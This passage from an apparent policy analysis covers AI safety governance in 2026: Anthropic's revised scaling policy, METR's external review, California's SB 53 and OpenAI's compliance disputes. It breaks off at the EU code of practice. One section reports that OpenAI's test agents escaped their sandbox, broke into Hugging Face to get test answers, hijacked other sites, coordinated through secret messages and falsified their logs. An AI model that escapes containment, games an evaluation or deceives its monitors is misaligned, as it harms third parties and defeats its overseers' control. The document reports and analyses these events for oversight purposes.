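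Anthropic had also been loosening the policy. Eight days before that launch, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that a method of bypassing the safeguards was more likely than insider theft to give many people access to an unguarded model. In October 2024 it had stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. In March 2025 it had dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives reasons for these changes, as the Seoul text requires.

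### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. The new policy lists the steps that Anthropic expects to take regardless of its rivals. It separately makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone.

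The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it plans to do itself is widest for AI systems that can automate research or speed it up dramatically. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to do ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test systematically for dangerous behaviour, and report the results publicly. In the terms lawyers use for Article 36, the recommendation is a duty of result, while the plan is mostly a duty of conduct.

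Anthropic also stopped listing the specific controls that future models would need, because it had found such lists too rigid. It thinks developers should instead argue convincingly that their systems are safe. It concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument, and thinks third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

An appendix keeps some promises to delay, but makes them depend on competitors.

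| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their overall standard, and to delay until it does |
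| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

If several companies are about equally advanced and one of them has weak safeguards, neither promise to delay applies. This plausibly describes the industry in 2026, and Anthropic judges for itself which situation it is in.

Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause with new duties to explain. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks. Each report must assess the overall level of risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic considers a model dangerous, it must say so even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. It must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it calls public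 targets rather than hard commitments, and grade its own progress toward them.

The policy lets Anthropic redact these reports on broad grounds, including legal obligations, trade secrets, public safety and privacy. However, the company promises to show the final, unredacted version to staff with regular clearance, who could object if the public version misled readers.

Outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that an outside reader could not judge whether its conclusions were right. Version 3.0 defined a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic decides whether each condition holds.

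### The argument over the change

Anthropic's official reason was competition. In version 3.0 it argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training while its competitors raced ahead.

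Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who worked on the revision, made a different argument, about honesty inside the company. A threshold such as "significantly helps" someone build a weapon leaves room for judgement, and test results are often ambiguous. If the required safeguards are years away, finding that the model has crossed the threshold would halt the business, so staff would face strong pressure to declare that it had not. On this view, a binding threshold makes the findings it depends on less reliable, and a company will be more candid about danger if admitting it does not force the company to stop.

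Critics reply that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, so a company that rewrites its promise as that point approaches was never bound by it. Hermle and Leicht predicted this pattern in 2024. Every developer can also make Kaplan's argument. If each company refuses to stop until the others do, none of them stops, and each can truthfully blame the rest.

The critics are right that nobody tested the promise to pause, and Anthropic's timing makes it hard to believe the company would have kept it. But the policy did bind Anthropic to some extent, since the company applied the expensive ASL-3 safeguards to a model that might not have needed them. The old policy seems to have worked as a deadline for building feasible safeguards.

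By Karnofsky's argument, if fear of an automatic pause had been distorting Anthropic's findings, the company should have become more willing after February 2026 to admit that it was near a threshold. Its reports later that year are a partial test of this.

### A separate document for California

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 began requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, Anthropic published a second framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet the statute. The Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary.

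Critics charge that the legally binding document is therefore the weaker one. Anthropic kept its most ambitious commitments, which then included the promise to pause, in the policy it could rewrite at will. It rewrote that policy two months later. The change did not by itself alter Anthropic's legal commitments, because the document it owed to California was separate.

Anthropic explains in version 3.0 that it wants the policy to concentrate on the worst risks rather than grow to cover every legal obligation. It adds in a footnote that the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, such as a threat to human existence, while laws like SB 53 define it with specific thresholds. This explanation has some merit, because the Californian definition covers much smaller disasters and the compliance framework is therefore wider in that respect.

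Separating the two documents still weakens the link between a company's promises and the penalties for breaking them. A company that fears lawsuits has reason to promise less in the document a court can enforce, and it can put its bolder statements in the other.

### How outside review began

METR was already checking the new Risk Reports before Anthropic gave it much access. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the February report, the first in the series, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about AI speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people judge such speedups. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating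 it.

In October METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments.

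A veto over publication is in tension with version 3.0, in which Anthropic had promised that outside reviewers could publish anything except confidential information. The promise probably did not apply, because this review was less extensive than the full process the policy describes. But readers had to trust that a harsher review would also have been published.

The terms improved on 15 October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, which would publish the results of its assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company supplied equipment and workspace but kept the power to require some redactions. Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details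 of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions.

### METR's estimate

By then METR had been working inside the company for two months. It published its findings on 5 November in two parts: an assessment of how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, and a review of the August report's public account of the same subject.

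According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work.

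Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which a computer or a marker can clearly grade. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.

| What METR compared with the earlier pace | Speed-up | Range |
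|---|---|---|
| Its overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2 times | 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it |
| Scores of Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| The same scores under other analytical choices | No single figure | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Scores on the index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times | Not reported |

The ranges are wide, and the narrower one, for the index, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also listed reasons why the true figure might be lower. One was that Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make any later pace look fast.

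METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but thought other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a commentary on the assessment, the consultant Brinsa (2026) notes that one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and that Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

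Access visibly affected METR's result by letting it date each model from the day most employees began using it and include models that Anthropic had never released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that someone looking only at public models could still see a single jump, at Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. That reading is much harder to defend when the internal models are included.

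### The August report and the factor of two

Anthropic's public report in August said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's policy, which by July the company had revised four times since version 3.0. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the July wording. Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes *or expects* progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation of research is a plausible cause.

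METR had read the private version of the August report, in which Anthropic was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought that figure more likely to be too high than too low, but it called it "plausible" that the overall factor exceeded two. From the numbers in that version, METR worked out a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

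Anthropic's public wording was defensible as a statement of its best guess, but it was incomplete. It would have led readers to think the company was safely below its threshold, when the company itself thought it might be above. It also left out that the gap on one of the main measures was three hundredths.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts the report's main conclusion that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it disagrees about the company's early warning line, which is meant to show when the danger is getting close, and finds it plausible that those models had already crossed it.

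This poses a difficulty for Karnofsky's argument. Crossing the threshold no longer obliged Anthropic to pause automatically, yet the company still told the public that an ambiguous result fell short of it. Companies may have other reasons to understate a result, such as how regulators, customers and rivals might react. But Anthropic had also written the more candid version and shown it to staff and METR, so the new policy seems to have produced more honesty in the private report than in the public one.

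### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but could not describe, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of improvement in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Bot Mutiny adds that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

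Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the removed details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

Both reasons favour secrecy, so outsiders cannot tell how much each one counted. Publishing a method of speeding up AI research is dangerous if one thinks the race is already too fast, which is the worry in Ding's model of laboratories that stay quiet to avoid spurring their rivals. Such a method is also among Anthropic's most valuable assets. METR recorded the company's reasoning without endorsing it, and regretted that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

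Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, has tried to check the result indirectly by asking whether a doubling is consistent with informal polls of staff. Staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. At first sight, that seems far too high for a company progressing only twice as fast.

Cotra reasons that progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms, and that AI has mainly sped up the algorithms. If each normally supplies half of the progress, and computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Improving algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and experiments get no more computing power, tripling the output requires nine times as much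 research labour. Cotra assumes algorithms improve two to three times as fast, which requires four to nine times the labour, and she raises the estimate to about ten because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

So the two numbers are compatible, but the check is weak because a poll of enthusiastic users is poor evidence and the result depends on the assumed shares. METR also treated the poll as very loose evidence. The redacted measures would presumably have been better.

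Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a trade-off for having the report. He supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators read the full assessment without revealing it to competitors. In his post on the August report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, he also admits that he was wrong to be sceptical of the Risk Reports at first, because Anthropic was voluntarily disclosing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information.

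This is a much fuller explanation than a British weapon review, which stays entirely inside the ministry. An outside body saw the evidence, reached its own conclusion and could tell the public that something was missing. But METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent, and METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its access to companies in future, which gives it a reason to hold back.

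### The securities filing

In early November 2026 Anthropic also told investors, in its S-1 filing, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Companies must file an S-1 before they sell shares to the American public, and they can face legal claims if it misleads buyers. METR published its assessment the same week, and on 6 November Cotra wrote that, based on her reading of the assessment, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

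On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It attributed this to its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not to anything it had observed in current models. The July wording allows this because it counts expected as well as observed progress. It also let Anthropic declare the threshold met without conceding that its August report had been wrong.

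The timing suggests that METR's work or securities law hastened the declaration, but Anthropic mentioned neither when it gave its reason. The declaration gives Karnofsky's side some support, because a company that had promised to stop at this point would have had much more reason to keep saying it was nearly there.

The practical consequences are modest. Under version 3.0, reaching this level of capability requires outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report, and calls for the security research, logging and testing in Anthropic's own plan. It does not trigger a pause, because Anthropic would have to delay its models only in one of the two situations in the appendix. Clear evidence of a lead would also be hard to show while OpenAI and Google are releasing comparable models.

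METR was already reviewing the reports, so the main new obligation was one that Anthropic had begun to meet voluntarily. Most of the other measures are internal. Risk Reports are due every three to six months, and the next one, due by February 2027, should be the first in which Anthropic has to account for those measures after crossing the threshold.

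## OpenAI and California's SB 53: when the published promise becomes law

Unlike Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework published under SB 53 is binding. Since January 2026, California has been able to seek penalties from large AI developers that violate their own frameworks. In February, OpenAI became the first developer publicly accused of doing so.

### What the statute requires

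The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, those that together with affiliated companies had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its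 developer or user.

The framework must address ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. But it only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. A company can set its thresholds wherever it likes and make very little use of outside assessors, as long as it describes its approach accurately and follows it.

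| What the developer owes | Who owes it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Reviewed at least once a year | The public |
| Reasons for a material change to the framework | Large developers | Within 30 days | The public |
| Report on a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers, but only large ones must summarise their risk assessments | By the time of release | The public |
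| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | The Office of Emergency Services |
| Warning of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours of discovery | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

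These rules settle some of the arguments over the Seoul commitments. In 2025 Google could say that publishing a report three weeks after release still kept its promise, but SB 53 requires a developer to publish the report by the day it gives outsiders the model, unless those outsiders are mainly helping to develop or evaluate it. A company must also publish a justification for any material change to its framework. xAI may have fallen short of this rule in June 2026, when it removed its numerical limits without explanation, if that change was material. SB 53 still lets developers decide how much a model must change before it needs a new report, the question that divided Google and the Midas Project, but their frameworks must explain how they decide.

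Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could therefore read it later, which the Seoul text does not provide for.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Neither Article 36 nor the Biological Weapons Convention's yearly declarations have a comparable penalty for lying.

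A false report is hard to detect from outside, so SB 53 protects some of the people who could expose one. Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents may go to the attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that their employer has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. If such an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the punishment anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These protections may be among the law's more useful parts, since defectors did far more than declarations to expose the Soviet weapons programme.

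The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For the smallest company in the "large" category, the maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they must file some of the reports.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of "high"

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, which means OpenAI thought the model could help someone do significant damage by hacking.

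*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, describes the argument that followed. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before the release, and argued that the company had therefore broken its own framework and so violated SB 53.

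OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report published with the model. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in OpenAI's tests, and internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, agreed. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on proxies.

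OpenAI's reading makes some sense. A model that hacks well but soon loses track of its task is less likely to do serious harm on its own, so strict safeguards against its hidden aims matter less. The critics objected mainly to procedure. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found the wording clear and thought OpenAI was trying to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it in time. Encode was one of the groups behind the bill, according to the California Legislature's analysis, so Calvin has a stake in a strict reading. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on tests of autonomous work, which made it hard to be confident that the new one lacked that ability.

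The critics have the better case on timing. If the wording was unclear, OpenAI could have amended the framework before it had a model that the clause might cover. SB 53 has a procedure for this, and a material change published with reasons would have been easy to defend. OpenAI instead put the clarification in the model's own safety report, which made it the only judge of a narrower reading that benefited it. The law's good-faith exemption would not fully protect OpenAI, because it covers statements about compliance but not the failure to comply.

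The case would still be difficult for the state. A court would first have to interpret a document that OpenAI wrote, and SB 53 has no rule about who benefits when a framework is ambiguous. A developer therefore gains something from vague drafting, contrary to the law's purpose.

The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex since, and the dispute produced no visible change in the model. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. A month later, the Midas Project made a second accusation. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had promised to publish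 risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its new Astra models. This complaint depends less on interpretation than the first, because outsiders can see whether the assessments were published.

### The agents that left the test

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, agents running on OpenAI models escaped their closed test environment and reached the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from carrying out attacks, in order to measure their full ability. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. These models were later than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the attack does not show that OpenAI had misjudged that model, but it does show how soon the question of autonomy,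 which OpenAI had answered with proxies, became a practical one.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI later told the state that it had not known what its agents were doing until Hugging Face informed it, days after the attack.

More cases became public over the following months, and the public learned of several of them from someone other than OpenAI.

| 2026 | What became public | Who made it public |
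|---|---|---|
| 16 July | A break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| Later in July | OpenAI's models were responsible; another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted on a code-sharing site | OpenAI |
| Late August | How the agents had coordinated and falsified some of their activity logs | METR and Redwood Research, with access granted by OpenAI |
| Early September | In May, OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website | Reuters |
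| 23 September | An OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government health database | Press reports |
| Mid-October | OpenAI had by now published 19 cases of agents misbehaving | OpenAI, by Fortune's count |
| Mid-November | OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | California's attorney general, citing OpenAI |

The last two figures may measure different things, since one covers published cases of misbehaviour and the other losses of control in tests. But the gap suggests the public record was far from complete in October.

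OpenAI also limited what the outside investigators could examine. METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, could look only at the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged having detected irregular activity in May. They agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. They could therefore explain what the agents did but not whether the company should have stopped them sooner.

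### Why no report was due

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and the result is death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, actually causes harm
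- a developer loses control of a model, and the result is death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour

Nobody was hurt, and there is no sign that the damage came near $1 billion, which rules out the first three. Under the first, a thief could copy a company's most dangerous model without triggering a report if nobody had yet died or been injured. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (San Francisco Public Press, 2025) reported that lawmakers had weakened the bill's duty to report hacking incidents before passing it.

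The fourth kind is closer to what happened. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the gap partly to the exemption for evaluations. But that exemption covers only tests *designed to elicit* deception of the developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. The agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their logs, which arguably deceived the company monitoring them. The state would still have had to find that this showed a material increase in catastrophic risk, which is a matter of judgement. The state's office decided otherwise and later said that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

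Two other parts of SB 53 did apply to internal testing. OpenAI's framework had to describe how it managed risks from its own use of models, including the risk of models getting around oversight, and OpenAI had to follow that description. It also had to send the state regular summaries of its assessments of those risks. Those summaries are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders can't know whether they included any warning signs before July. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised, combined information about critical incidents each year from January 2027, but it need not include incidents below the threshold.

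Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Nobody can know whether an auditor would have found the flaw in OpenAI's test environment, but an auditor would have had a legal right to look. METR and Redwood had only the access that OpenAI chose to give them.

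### The attorney general's demands

California Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation into OpenAI by early September and sent the company a subpoena at the end of that month, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The subpoena legally required OpenAI to hand over the information the state requested.

In mid-November Bonta sued OpenAI. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is accurate, OpenAI gave a partial answer, as the US government did about its biodefence projects, but this time the body asking can go to court.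 The office also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and of misleading the public with assurances that it tested models under strict control. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI did not comment in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026).

Although those two accusations closely resemble what SB 53 forbids, the complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws instead. Unfair competition law can cover breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 may still play a part in the case. The older laws have advantages for the state because they do not depend on SB 53's narrow definition of a critical incident, and they let the state ask a court to order changes in how OpenAI works, whereas SB 53's main remedy is a capped penalty.

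Others can use unfair competition law too. Four advocacy groups did so that same month, suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). SB 53 would not have let these groups sue.

The first legal test of OpenAI's published safety promises may therefore come under laws written long before SB 53. SB 53 may still have helped indirectly by requiring OpenAI to make specific promises that a prosecutor can quote.

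### What changed OpenAI's conduct

OpenAI changed how it works in 2026. Axios reported that in August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. That month it also asked California to strengthen SB 53, though it had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and testing its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

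OpenAI described longer-lasting measures in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It now trains frontier models without live internet access, continually tests the containment with its strongest models, and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

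These are changes in conduct, and some of them set the company back, because a frontier company loses ground to its rivals with every day of training it gives up. They are better documented than any that weapon reviews or biological declarations have produced, though OpenAI is the main source for them.

SB 53's reporting duty probably did not cause the stricter reviews. The law had been in force for more than six months when the agents reached Hugging Face, and the state did not require a report of the attack. Since January, the law had also required OpenAI's framework to describe how the company reviewed risks before using a model extensively in-house, but the stricter reviews came only after the attack.

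The incidents explain the September pause much better, because OpenAI gave one of them as its reason. But incidents alone do not seem to have been enough. OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May, the month its agents hijacked the German website, and announced no pause then. Calvin thinks it carried on "business as usual" despite the red flags. In July, the agents attacked a company that noticed, stopped the attack and disclosed it publicly. The July attack was also larger, which may partly explain the different response, but the simplest reading is that OpenAI acted once an outsider had made the problem impossible to handle privately.

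Other pressures arrived at about the same time. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for a slowdown. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reported that the US Federal Trade Commission was widening its own inquiry at the end of September. Bonta also had influence over OpenAI from before the attack. He had negotiated with it over its conversion into a more conventional business, and the California Attorney General's Office claimed in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that it had won concessions ensuring the company would prioritise safety. The effects of these pressures cannot be separated.

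OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53 is weaker evidence that the company has changed its mind. A tougher law would also bind its competitors, and asking for one commits OpenAI to little until the Legislature acts. The safety cases are more interesting because they are a duty to explain that OpenAI imposed on itself. Staff must now give reasons before they move a model closer to the public, while there is still time to change the plan. The value of this duty depends largely on who can reject a weak argument, and OpenAI's reading of its own framework in February is a reason for caution.

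### Should companies write their own rules?

Defenders of SB 53 argue that letting companies write their own frameworks is the best way to start regulating a technology that changes this fast, though they don't claim that the law would have prevented the attack. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer, gives the fullest version of this argument. Governments face what it calls an evidence dilemma. If they write detailed rules now, they may lock in bad ones, and if they wait for proof, serious harm may come first. The report argues that because the companies hold most of the technical knowledge, the state should let them design their own safety practices, make them disclose the evidence, and give public bodies the means to check it.

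The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto. It also won political support. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called SB 53 a "victory for reasonable voices" in TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. SB 53 also required by law what the better companies were already doing, so a rival could no longer gain by publishing nothing. This matters because many of the Seoul signatories had stayed silent.

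Some of the people making this case have since moved to companies that would be regulated. Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report, now works at OpenAI. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the report's writers, is now at Anthropic, and another writer went to California's Office of Emergency Services. The report discloses all these moves, and they do not make the argument wrong.

A more serious problem is that SB 53 relies heavily on trust and provides for very little verification. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and incident reports, but the statute gives it no power to test a model or inspect a laboratory. The attorney general can sue, but must first have reason to suspect a violation. The Carnegie report concedes much of this and recommends that California build up its capacity for evaluation and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

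Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the standard as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Companies have an incentive to promise little because modest promises are easier to keep, as Anthropic's two separate documents already illustrate. They may also amend an inconvenient promise if they publish a reason.

Still, a law that required only honesty would be worth having if it made companies honest, and the Carnegie argument should be judged by the evidence SB 53 brings out. So far the record is poor. The most important facts about AI risk in 2026 came from a hacked company, reporters, outside researchers whom OpenAI let in, and a lawsuit. The information produced under SB 53 has been mostly confidential, and the state's first public summaries are not due until 2027.

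### What California has added and proposed

New York and Illinois have passed laws that resemble SB 53. New York's original bill had stiffer fines and also covered models derived from the most advanced ones. In September 2026, Wiener and legislators from both states asked the leading companies to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development, according to Capitol Releases. The request coincided with the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's first model to reach its "critical" level for cybersecurity, one step above the level that caused the February dispute.

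California has begun to supply the missing checks. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes two recently signed laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that can assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The laws begin to build a profession that barely exists, but auditors still need clients that are willing or required to be audited.

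On 18 November, days after the suit against OpenAI, Newsom published recommendations that would create the obligation. The state, rather than each company, would set minimum safety standards. Companies would have to have their models independently tested during training, development and deployment, report more kinds of incident, and prepare verified plans for containing or shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successors without human input.

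Newsom contrasted this with President Trump's approach, saying Trump was letting "the fox guard the henhouse" by leaving regulation to the companies. The same criticism applies in part to SB 53. The recommendations amount to an admission that the law was not enough, although Newsom's office describes them as the next step in the same framework.

If the Legislature adopts the proposals, California will go well beyond a duty to explain. Independent testers would check what companies report, and the state could stop companies without proving that they broke a promise. The proposals would still need a definition of an emergency and officials capable of recognising one, and the companies would presumably fight both. Newsom leaves office in January, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation once in office, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI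 Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

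## Meta and the European code of practice: refusing to sign and owing an explanation anyway

California lets each company write the safety framework it must follow, while the European Union had independent experts write one code for all developers. A company may decline to sign the code if it can show that it meets its legal duties another way. In July 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and develops the Llama and Muse models, became the best-known company to decline.

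### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI fall on models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that they are capable enough to cause harm across the whole European market. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, the provider of such a model must:

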